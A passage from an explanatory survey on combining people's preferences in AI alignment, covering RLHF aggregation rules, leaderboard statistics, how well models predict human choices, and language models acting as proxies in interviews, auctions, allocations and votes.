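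This can make everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99% of users value response X at 1 and the other 1% value it at 0.4, while everyone values Y at 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF chooses Y because its lowest value is higher than X's, and average utility falls from about 0.99 to 0.5. The method also assumes that the groups' rewards are on a common scale, but the scale of each group's estimated rewards depends on how consistently that group chooses.

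In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) allow intermediate positions by maximising average utility subject to limits on how much any person or group may lose. If the 1% must get at least 0.45, the best policy gives X and Y half the time each, for an average of 0.75.

Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise everything a model does in a vector of impacts, such as how much it favours younger patients or shorter waiting times. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, her gain from using the model is a weighted sum of the impacts. Software can then find the best model by solving a standard problem, in which each protected group adds a constraint. They apply this method to people's choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. Developers have to know the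 relevant features and estimate each person's weights separately, which ordinary RLHF data rarely allow.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that protects groups using only one comparison per user. The algorithm keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. After each comparison, it updates the mixes for all the groups that the user belongs to. A new user gets a blend of her groups' mixes. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion ratio approaches 1.

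Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, who were divided into six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They generated comparisons from some people's ratings and evaluated the results on others.

| Method | Average ratio for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
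| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility compared with picking coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. However, the test treats ratings as utilities, and the researchers chose the groups partly based on some of the ratings. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings of six answers about why the sky is blue, the ratios were 1.07 for groupwise learning and 1.36 for Nash learning.

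Neither test trained a language model to write new responses. The algorithm also has to be told in advance which groups matter and which of them each user belongs to. Adding more groups requires little extra data unless the groups are small. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users requires roughly ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

### Raters who exaggerate

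Borda's rule gives raters a reason to lie. In the first example, A's supporters can lower B's score by claiming to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them do this, B's score falls below 0.6 and A gets the highest reward. Paid annotators may not care enough to try, but people might if the model they are rating will advise voters or allocate public money.

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed estimating each rater's weights separately and then taking the median for each feature. Suppose three raters give detail weights of 1, 2 and 9. If the third claims 30 instead, the average rises from 4 to 11, but the median stays at 2. With enough raters and data, and under certain assumptions about which responses the data cover, a rater gains almost nothing by lying.

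The median does not reflect how strongly the third rater feels, even if she is telling the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method that gives raters no reason to lie has some loss of this kind, and that in the worst case, with k raters, it does k times worse than the best policy.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, all such methods in effect offer each person a menu of possible models that depends only on what other people report, and give her the one she likes best. Drawing one rater at random and following her preferences works this way. So does taking a separate vote on every choice the model will face, because only the direction of a person's preference counts and exaggerating it has no effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected utility as the random draw by making some of its choices at random, so developers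 don't have to risk letting one eccentric rater decide everything.

### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts, looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Contributors write the notes and others rate them. The system then fits a model in which

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

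It learns positions and slants from the ratings alone, with no survey of anyone's politics. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Suppose raters have positions of +1 or −1, and both the baseline and everyone's leniency are 0. If 90 raters at +1 all call a note helpful (1) and 10 raters at −1 all call it unhelpful (0), its average rating is 0.9, but the model fits the ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A second note that 80% of each camp find helpful has a lower average rating, 0.8, but it ranks higher because its helpfulness is 0.8 and its slant is 0. The actual system also penalises large values of both, helpfulness more heavily than slant, so a note needs broad support before its score rises.

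Requiring support from both camps protects against a large camp outvoting a smaller one, and makes it harder for a group of like-minded people to push a note through. But most notes never appear as a result. One camp can block an accurate note by refusing to call it helpful, and coordinated raters could pretend to belong to the other camp. A developer could fit a reward model the same way and train only on the helpfulness part. The resulting assistant would favour answers that both camps accept. That is a reasonable goal when summarising a political dispute, but a poor one when answering a question on which one camp is wrong.

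### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each from visitors' votes, so what applies to rewards for responses also applies to its ranking. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model's average utility could be roughly β times lower than another listed model's.

If A, B and C are chatbots instead of responses, B leads when the site draws C more than half as often as it draws A or B, and otherwise A leads. Retiring a weak chatbot can therefore change which of the strong ones comes first. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so it doesn't draw the two chatbots in a pair independently. For some ways of choosing pairs, Gölz and colleagues found no limit on how much worse the leader can be than the best chatbot. They don't estimate how far Chatbot Arena's real ranking is from the best one.

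In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticized the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received about 30%. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing many models, which can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking for the reason above.

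The operators replied that the critique contained factual errors and that they had announced their policy on testing unreleased models in 2024. They argued that a developer who chooses to submit fewer models for testing isn't being treated unfairly.

Part of this dispute is about statistics. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true value by luck. New votes after the release remove this advantage, but not the advantage of having found the version that best suits the site's visitors, who may want different things from other users. This had happened earlier that month with Llama 4. Meta reached second place with an unreleased version tuned for conversation, and when the operators added the released version, it came 32nd.

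Gölz and colleagues suggest trying Copeland's rule or the voting rule behind Nash learning. Copeland's rule would put A first no matter how often C took part, as long as every pair had enough votes to identify the majority. Nash learning's rule gives each model a probability instead of a rank, and if one model beats all the others, the rest get 0. Chatbot Arena also publishes separate rankings for categories such as coding and mathematics. These help people who know what they need, but each category still combines the votes of users who disagree.

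## How well models predict what people choose

Researchers can compare methods for learning preferences by fitting each one to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the remaining choices. This test works equally well for an economist's formula, a survey or a language model. But a score such as 80% correct means little until we know how well a crude guess would do and how predictable people's choices are.

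### Measuring a model against what is achievable

Suppose 90% of a café's customers order coffee and the rest order tea. A model that predicts coffee for everyone is right 90% of the time but never identifies a tea drinker. A model that predicted whether share prices would rise and was right 55% of the time would be far more impressive.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore calculate how much of the achievable improvement over a naive guess a model captures:

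completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg and colleagues applied this to data from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the certain payment they considered equal in value to each of 50 gambles. The naive prediction was the gamble's average payout. Expected utility theory, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, adds a curve for how much people value money. Cumulative prospect theory, by Tversky and Kahneman, also allows for people treating gains and losses differently and misjudging probabilities. In the version that fitted best, a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 95% chance as only 70%. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted each student's answer from the average of other students' answers to the same gamble.

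| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Other students' average answer | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43/38.23, or 95%. Its error is still large, but nearly all of it comes from students giving different answers to the same gamble. A better formula using the same prizes and probabilities could reduce the error only slightly, though information about each student might reduce it further.

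Raw error rates can also mislead when we compare datasets. A leading theory of how people play simple games predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another. The theory was about equally complete on both sets (68% and 67%), but moves in the second set were easier to predict.

A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) checks for this by measuring how badly a theory fits randomly generated behaviour. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Liang reports that prospect theory scored only 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, on a scale where 0 means it can fit any pattern. Prospect theory's 95% completeness is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Gambles with more outcomes are a harder test.

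To predict individuals' choices, researchers need to know how consistently each person answers, so they usually ask the same question again some weeks later. If Ana picks the option she prefers 85% of the time, her two answers agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A model that always predicted her preferred option would be right 85% of the time, so her consistency is a useful benchmark for the model's accuracy but not a strict upper limit.

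### Theories and neural networks on the same gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to follow the structure of an existing theory and could learn only its curves, such as the one relating sums of money to how much people value them. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which a model correctly predicts which gamble most people chose.

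| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network did best mainly because it processed both gambles together, so the value of one could depend on the other. The mixture model keeps most of that advantage in a form people can understand. It has two curves for the value of money and two for probabilities, and it blends them differently depending on the pair of gambles.

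The differences look small partly because the majority choice is uncertain. If 55% of people prefer a gamble and researchers collect 50 independent choices, that gamble wins a majority only about 72% of the time, so even a perfect model would often seem wrong when preferences are this close. A short formula can also compete with a network. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), software searched for formulas that fitted the same dataset, and one reached 82.4%, practically the same as prospect theory with learned curves.

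Peterson and colleagues found that the networks needed thousands of problems to predict better than theories devised by people. With only a few hundred, the theories predicted better. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report a similar result from an open competition with 210 training problems and 60 test problems. They scored each model by the number of people one would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, a machine-learning system that used a behavioural theory's predictions as inputs, scored 23.7. A purely behavioural model came second with 22.7, and the only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

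A model trained on more data from the same source can still learn the peculiarities of that source. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that participants in Peterson's online experiment often chose almost at random between two gambles even when one was clearly better. A network trained on laboratory choices, with random errors added, predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't trained on them. Peterson's networks may therefore have learned, in part, how carelessly people answer online.

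According to Liang, flexible algorithms predict choices between gambles better than economic models when the training and test data come from the same experiment, but worse when the data come from different experiments. The economic models have the advantage when the new experiment uses different gambles. Differences between datasets may also help explain why large comparisons of models contradict each other. Agassi and Plonsky note that a version of prospect theory won one such comparison, while versions of a rival theory won two prediction competitions.

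### Predicting what shoppers pick

A conjoint survey usually asks each person only a dozen or so questions, too few to train a separate neural network for each respondent. The standard statistical method, hierarchical Bayes, estimates how preferences vary across all respondents and uses that to make each person's estimate more stable. In 2005 Theodoros Evgeniou and colleagues compared hierarchical Bayes and two other established methods with a machine-learning method that keeps the weights small so that they don't fit the noise in people's answers. In simulated surveys, the machine-learning method never did worse than the best of the three established methods. Simulations can't show which method would predict real purchases best, because the researchers decide how the simulated shoppers choose.

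James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe have since tested whether a language model can replace some of the respondents. Training the model on earlier surveys brought its answers about new features of a familiar product closer to those of real shoppers. The training didn't help with new kinds of product or with differences between groups of customers, so an accurate forecast for a new toothpaste flavour doesn't show that the model can forecast demand for a laptop.

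### One model for many experiments

Each of these models handles one type of choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues instead trained a single model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, which they had rewritten as plain text. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices.

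Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the options picked by participants who weren't in its training data, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices in experiments with new cover stories, altered rules and unfamiliar subject matter. When Centaur played whole tasks by itself, it reproduced some of the variety between people. In one learning task, it repeated whatever had earned a reward in some runs, planned ahead in others, and did a bit of both in the rest, as people do.

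Critics dispute what this success means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour explains the thinking behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested Centaur with missing or misleading instructions, and on some tasks it still predicted choices better than the specialised models. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the earlier choices and may not need to understand what the participant was trying to do.

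Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts a wide range of behaviour as a first step towards a theory. As an example, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model predicted badly, and used them to improve the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This shows that such a model can help researchers explain behaviour, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Centaur itself explains nothing. The lack of a mechanism matters for learning preferences, because someone who only has Centaur's predictions can't tell whether a person chose an option because she wanted it, because she misunderstood it or because she always presses the left button.

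### Simulating particular people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate each of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and a language model then answered survey questions as that person, with the interview transcript in its prompt. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The study's headline figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second.

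Simulations given only people's demographic characteristics, such as age and gender, scored 71% on the same measure. With that score as the baseline and people's own consistency (100%) as the target, the interviews closed about half the gap: (85 − 71)/(100 − 71) = 48%.

In a 2025 study with much less encouraging results, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", simulations based on people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answers and the corresponding person's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers or of the population's averages.

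The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Park's figure includes credit for answers that most people share, while Toubia's measures only differences between people. Suppose 90% of people say yes to a question, and 92% give the same answer when asked again. A simulation that says yes for everyone is right 90% of the time, so its score relative to people's own consistency is 98%. But its correlation with their answers is zero, because it can't tell who says no.

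A model can predict a group's choices well without predicting its members' choices well. If it predicts that 52% of a town will vote for a candidate and 51% do, its error is one percentage point. But it could have assigned those votes to residents at random, and it would then predict only about half of the individual votes correctly. That model may be accurate enough for a pollster, but not for an assistant that has to act for one resident.

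The twins were also tested on new experiments, while Park's interviews covered people's lives and views broadly, including subjects that came up again in the survey. If someone talks about her religion in an interview, her answers to several survey questions become easier to predict, but her reaction to an unfamiliar product is harder to infer.

### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can predict what people want from life as a whole. They showed pairs of short life stories to a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The 28 basic stories described people's work, families, friendships and deaths. For each pair, the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age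 at death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work. They collected GPT-5.4's answers before publishing any survey results, so those results couldn't have been in its training data.

About 2,000 people saw one pair again four weeks later. To separate random answers from real differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues compared how often people agreed with themselves and with each other. They estimated that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and that on an average pair 80% truly prefer one life and 20% the other. The table shows how often different predictions match a person's choice. The figures marked "estimated" follow from these results.

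| Prediction of a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer (estimated) | 71% |
| Her own choice four weeks later | 74% |
| What she truly prefers (estimated) | 85% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices 18 points better than a coin toss. A method that gives everyone the same answer can gain at most 21 points, so GPT-5.4 achieved about 86% of that possible improvement. A method that knew each person's preferences could gain 35 points, and GPT-5.4 achieved only about half of that. GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does, partly because its answers are less erratic and closer to the majority view. It can do this without knowing anything about the individual.

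When Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model people's age, gender, marital status and number of children, its predictions hardly improved. Adding those people's answers to eight questions about subjects such as money, work and risk didn't help much either. This resembles the result for digital twins, although Park's much longer interviews did seem to help.

The study also compared trade-offs between income and other parts of life. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its choices implied that, relative to income, longevity was worth about 45% more and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less than people's choices implied. Neither difference was statistically significant. After reasoning, it predicted more accurately which story people would choose, but it overvalued longevity by about 127%, a clear difference. A model can therefore get better at predicting choices while its choices reflect people's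 reasons less accurately.

The order of the stories also affected choices, apart from the lives they described. People slightly favoured the story they saw first, but when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the second about five times as strongly as people favoured the first.

These results are for hypothetical choices by American adults, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 could predict what people would give up for a longer life if they really had to choose, or what people in other countries want. Smaller OpenAI models did worse, so the result doesn't apply to language models in general.

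### What simulated answers distort

Simulated people's answers vary too little. In the life-story study, GPT-5.4 answered as if at random only 9% of the time when it didn't reason first. If researchers asked it to choose between a typical pair of lives 1,000 times, about 956 answers would favour the same life, whereas 1,000 real people would split about 710 to 290. Repeating the question makes the simulated poll look precise, but it is closer to asking one person many times than to asking 1,000 people.

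In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found the same problem when they had ChatGPT imitate respondents to American political surveys. Its answers were close to people's on average but varied less, and the relationships between respondents' characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Small changes to the prompt also changed the results, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

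Asking a model to imitate people from a particular group can restore some variation, but the differences may be stereotypes. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared language models' answers with those of people from various demographic groups. The models often described a group as outsiders imagine it, and made its members seem more alike than they are. For instance, a model asked to answer as a blind person may mention blindness in every reply, although blind people also talk about other subjects. A developer who used such answers to represent minorities could seem to have consulted them, while learning mostly what other people have written about them.

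The format of a question can also influence a model's answer more than the content. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave many language models an American census survey and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. After they corrected for this, many models' answers were close to an even split between the options. Researchers can shuffle the order to cancel out this kind of bias, but shuffling doesn't add the missing information about what people think.

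Comparing simulated answers with real ones can reveal these errors if the comparison covers the people and questions that matter. Toubia's digital twins were more accurate for better educated, richer and politically moderate people. A check on the average participant would have missed that difference, and a company that relied on the twins would serve these groups better than others.

### Predicting a mistake

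A perfect predictor would also predict people's errors. Peterson's mixture model is more accurate because it includes a fixed chance that people will pick a gamble whose outcomes are all worse than those of the alternative. But an assistant that copied the model's predictions when choosing gambles for people would sometimes leave them with less money for no reason. Even perfect predictions therefore wouldn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, of separating what people want from their mistakes.

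In the Zurich experiment, the fitted model treats a 95% chance as if it were about 70%. An adviser who follows it would recommend a certain €75 over a 95% chance of €100. This may be good advice for a client who hates the thought of ending up with nothing, but a client who simply finds probabilities hard to judge would probably want the adviser to correct her. Both clients could make the same choices, so a higher completeness score can't help the adviser tell them apart.

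Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4, too, may have learned people's biases along with their preferences. They suggest testing language models on decisions where researchers know the best answer and people often get it wrong. If a model chooses better than people do on these decisions, it may be doing more than copying their mistakes. But nobody knows how much income a longer life is worth, so success on the test would be only indirect evidence that the model is right about that.

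Evidence collected after a choice can help when the consequences of that choice appear quickly. In the television-shopping experiment, a model that perfectly predicted customers' first ratings would have scored the two chatbots almost equally, although one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

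## Language models that interview, bid and vote for people

*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, an essay by Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins, argues that menus, grades and ballots all discard information about people. A menu reduces everything a diner might want to a few dozen dishes, an employer sees a diploma instead of years of coursework, and a citizen with detailed views on many issues picks one of a few candidates. Schneier and Collins call these "lossy bottlenecks", after communication channels that lose information. They suggest that AI could remove them by taking in a full description of what each person wants. In politics, a phone could learn its owner's views and vote for her on many issues, though they call this science fiction for now.

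Ordinary language can carry far more information than a vote. A vote for one of four candidates carries at most 2 bits, while 200 words of English carry roughly 1,000, going by Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter. But if Ana writes 200 words about schools and never mentions trams, a model's vote for her on a tram line is a guess. Richer descriptions also help less when everyone gets the same outcome than when each person can get a different one. A town either builds the tram line or doesn't, so it still has to combine people's preferences.

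### Interviews by a language model

A language model can interview a person, choosing each question based on her earlier answers, and then predict what she would decide in new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Each participant had five minutes to convey her preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles she would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. She then judged new examples, and GPT-4 predicted her answers.

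GPT-4 asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences without being interviewed or, only when the preferences were about articles, labelled existing articles. The score for each prediction was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 80% for yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

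Interviews beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three subjects. But with only 20 to 30 people per method and subject, the advantage over other methods was statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

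Questions can help because people overlook cases when they describe what they want. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. But a fixed list of carefully designed questions might have revealed the same oversight, and the experiment didn't include one.

An interviewer can also ask leading questions. GPT-4 asked one participant which online communities he took part in and what drew him to them, which presupposes that he took part in some. Li and colleagues compared how people judged the test examples after an interview and after writing a paragraph, and found no difference in the share who said yes. This check would miss interviews that pushed some people towards yes and others towards no.

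It also provides little evidence about models set up to persuade. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with the help of an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

### Bidding on combinations

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and six items already make 63 possible bundles. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, showed that an auctioneer who chooses questions step by step needs to learn a smaller fraction of the bundle values as the number of items grows. But with many items, even a small fraction can be more values than a person can report.

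A proxy is software that answers the auctioneer for a bidder. The auctioneer proposes a bundle and prices, and the proxy either accepts or updates its estimate of what bundles are worth to the bidder. A classical proxy reports values only for bundles it has asked the bidder about. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate the values of the other bundles. They measured how many exchanges with each bidder it took to reach 75% efficiency, meaning an allocation worth three-quarters as much to the bidders as the best possible one.

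| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses unknown values | 4 |
| The same, after one open question | 2 |

The savings came from guessing, since letting the model choose the questions made little difference by itself. But if a bidder's proxy guesses that headphones are worth €80 to her when they are worth €70, she may have to pay €80. Huang and colleagues therefore multiplied every guess by 0.75, which would give €60 here. That protects her from overpaying, but she would lose the headphones to someone who bids €65.

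They also tested a hybrid proxy that phases out the guesses and returns to classical questions. It progressed quickly at first and still reached the best allocation, but the classical proxy took about ten fewer exchanges to learn a bidder's values exactly.

GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also ran their proxies, so the bidders and proxies probably filled gaps in the descriptions in similar ways. Huang and colleagues found that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions, but both models could still be wrong about a real person's values.

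### Choosing courses and tasks

Some business schools use software to allocate courses. Students report a value for each course and adjustments for pairs that complement or duplicate each other, and they often make mistakes. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added a written description of each student's preferences. A language model used the description to answer roughly 300 questions about which of two timetables the student would prefer, and those answers trained a model of how she values courses. In simulations, this raised the value of the courses students received by 19.3% compared with using their original reports alone. Having students answer 20 such questions themselves raised it by 14.2%.

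The proxy gave the right answer only about 72% of the time. To limit the damage from wrong answers, the researchers replaced the usual loss, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model of the student's values gives to the proxy's answer. This reduces the influence of surprising answers on the model. For example, if p is 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new one with q = 0.5 is 1.8. With the usual loss, the gain was only 8.3%.

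They also replaced the proxy with simulated answers that were wrong at random.

| Share of correct answers | Change in the value of a student's courses |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

A proxy that is right only slightly more than half the time can therefore leave a student worse off than having no proxy. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values minimise the training loss whenever the proxy's accuracy exceeds 50%, but 300 answers are probably too few for so many errors to average out.

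The language model also helped less than would be expected if its errors were random and occurred at a similar rate, with a gain of 19.3% instead of about 26.5%. One wrong interpretation of a description may lead to the same mistake in many answers, which would explain the difference, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The simulation gave every course unlimited places, so it tested how well the proxy learned preferences but not what happens when students compete for places.

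Rusak and colleagues tested a language-model proxy on 781 online workers, who described the tasks they liked and ranked 50 tasks. Most workers left much of the list in its random starting order. Their final rankings were an average of 19 moves from that order, while fully sorting a random list takes about 39. A language model then read each description and estimated the worker's utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, using lotteries between the worker's favourite and least favourite tasks.

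The researchers grouped the workers into simulated markets and compared three ways of giving each person one task:

- Workers received equal budgets of artificial money to buy chances of getting tasks, and the language model's utilities determined what they bought.
- Workers took turns in a random order, and each got the highest remaining task on her own ranking.
- Each worker applied for a single task and risked getting nothing.

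Two days later, 704 workers returned and chose between the tasks these methods had given them, without knowing which method had produced each task. When workers wanted different tasks, about 45% chose the task from the single application, 35% the one from their own rankings and 20% the one from the language model. When many wanted the same tasks, the language model's share rose substantially, but workers most often chose the tasks from their own rankings.

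This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that people preferred the language model's matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition. The methods differed in both their allocation rules and their source of preferences, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the proxy. Two of the three authors have a financial interest in a company that uses generative AI for research.

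### Voting from a profile

In 2024 Jairo Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. An early version of the paper reported that the models predicted choices they hadn't seen with 69–76% accuracy, and did better for liberal and college-educated participants. The models were more accurate than a rule that assumed people supported every policy of the candidate closest to their own politics. They can therefore recover some of the preferences about individual policies that a vote for a whole programme doesn't record.

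Whether such accuracy is good enough for voting depends on whether the errors favour one side. Suppose 480 residents support a tram line and 520 oppose it. If their proxies are wrong about 10% of each group, they cast 432 + 52 = 484 votes in favour and the line loses. If the proxies instead represent every supporter correctly but mistake 10% of opponents for supporters, they make 52 errors rather than 100, but they cast 480 + 52 = 532 votes in favour and the line wins.

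Another 2024 study, by Joshua Yang and colleagues, compared language models' votes with people's in an experiment on funding city projects. The order of the projects and the voting method affected the models' votes. Giving the models descriptions of different voters reduced some of these biases, but the researchers warned that using models as voters could make collective decisions less diverse.

### Statements that represent a population

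A proxy that votes still has to choose from somebody else's list of options. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a language model write the options too. They collected 100 US residents' views on abortion policy and summarised them in five statements, each meant to represent 20 people. The process has three steps:

1. Find the statement for which the 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
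2. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

If the model could predict everyone's ratings perfectly and always find the best statement, there could never be 20 people who all rated some other statement "excellent" but all received a statement they rated lower. When the first of any 20 people who rate the same statement excellent receives a statement, the other 19 are still waiting, so the process could choose the one they all rate excellent. If it chooses a different statement, that statement must also have at least 20 ratings that high, so the first person still receives a statement they consider excellent.

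Real models make errors when they predict people's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o was off by 0.93 on average. After reading a person's written answers and ratings of four other statements, it put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. It was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find them.

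They then showed the five statements to another 100 US residents and matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their views "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is stronger evidence than the simulated auctions, because people judged the results themselves. But the five statements only describe a disagreement about abortion, so a legislature would still have to choose a policy.

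In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up to that work, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculated how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points and the generated statements can fall short by up to δ, a group may lose up to 2β + δ points. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. If some predictions are wrong by 3 points, the guarantee allows a loss of 6, the full length of the scale. Real losses may be much smaller, as they were in the paper's simulations.

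The follow-up also allocates words in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority gets nine-tenths of the words, because equal space would be misleading. On three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city, the method scored 10–40% higher than most alternatives.

However, GPT-4o gave those scores in place of the people who had written the comments. Boehmer and colleagues used different instructions for scoring than for building the statements, and the two sets of predictions were only weakly correlated. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one set of predictions must be a poor guide to what people thought.

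The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, is instead designed to find one statement that a whole group can accept. Members write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the winner is chosen by the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the language model revises it.

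The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views were closer together after the process. This advantage is modest, but a model can draft statements for many groups at once. A shared statement can conceal a minority's objections, which a set of opposing statements would show.

### What a proxy adds to a person's views

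A proxy that has little information about a person fills the gaps with assumptions from its training. One remedy is to have it abstain or ask the person when it is uncertain. This works only if the proxy can detect when it is relying on such assumptions, and each question takes up some of the time the proxy was meant to save.

These assumptions can also make people look more alike. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared the minimum prices that people and language models set as sellers in an auction. People's prices ranged from 0 to 100, while the models' prices never exceeded 80 and varied less. The models' profits were at least as high as people's, so comparing profits alone would have missed the loss of variety. However, the models weren't acting for particular people, and detailed descriptions of individuals might have restored some of the differences.

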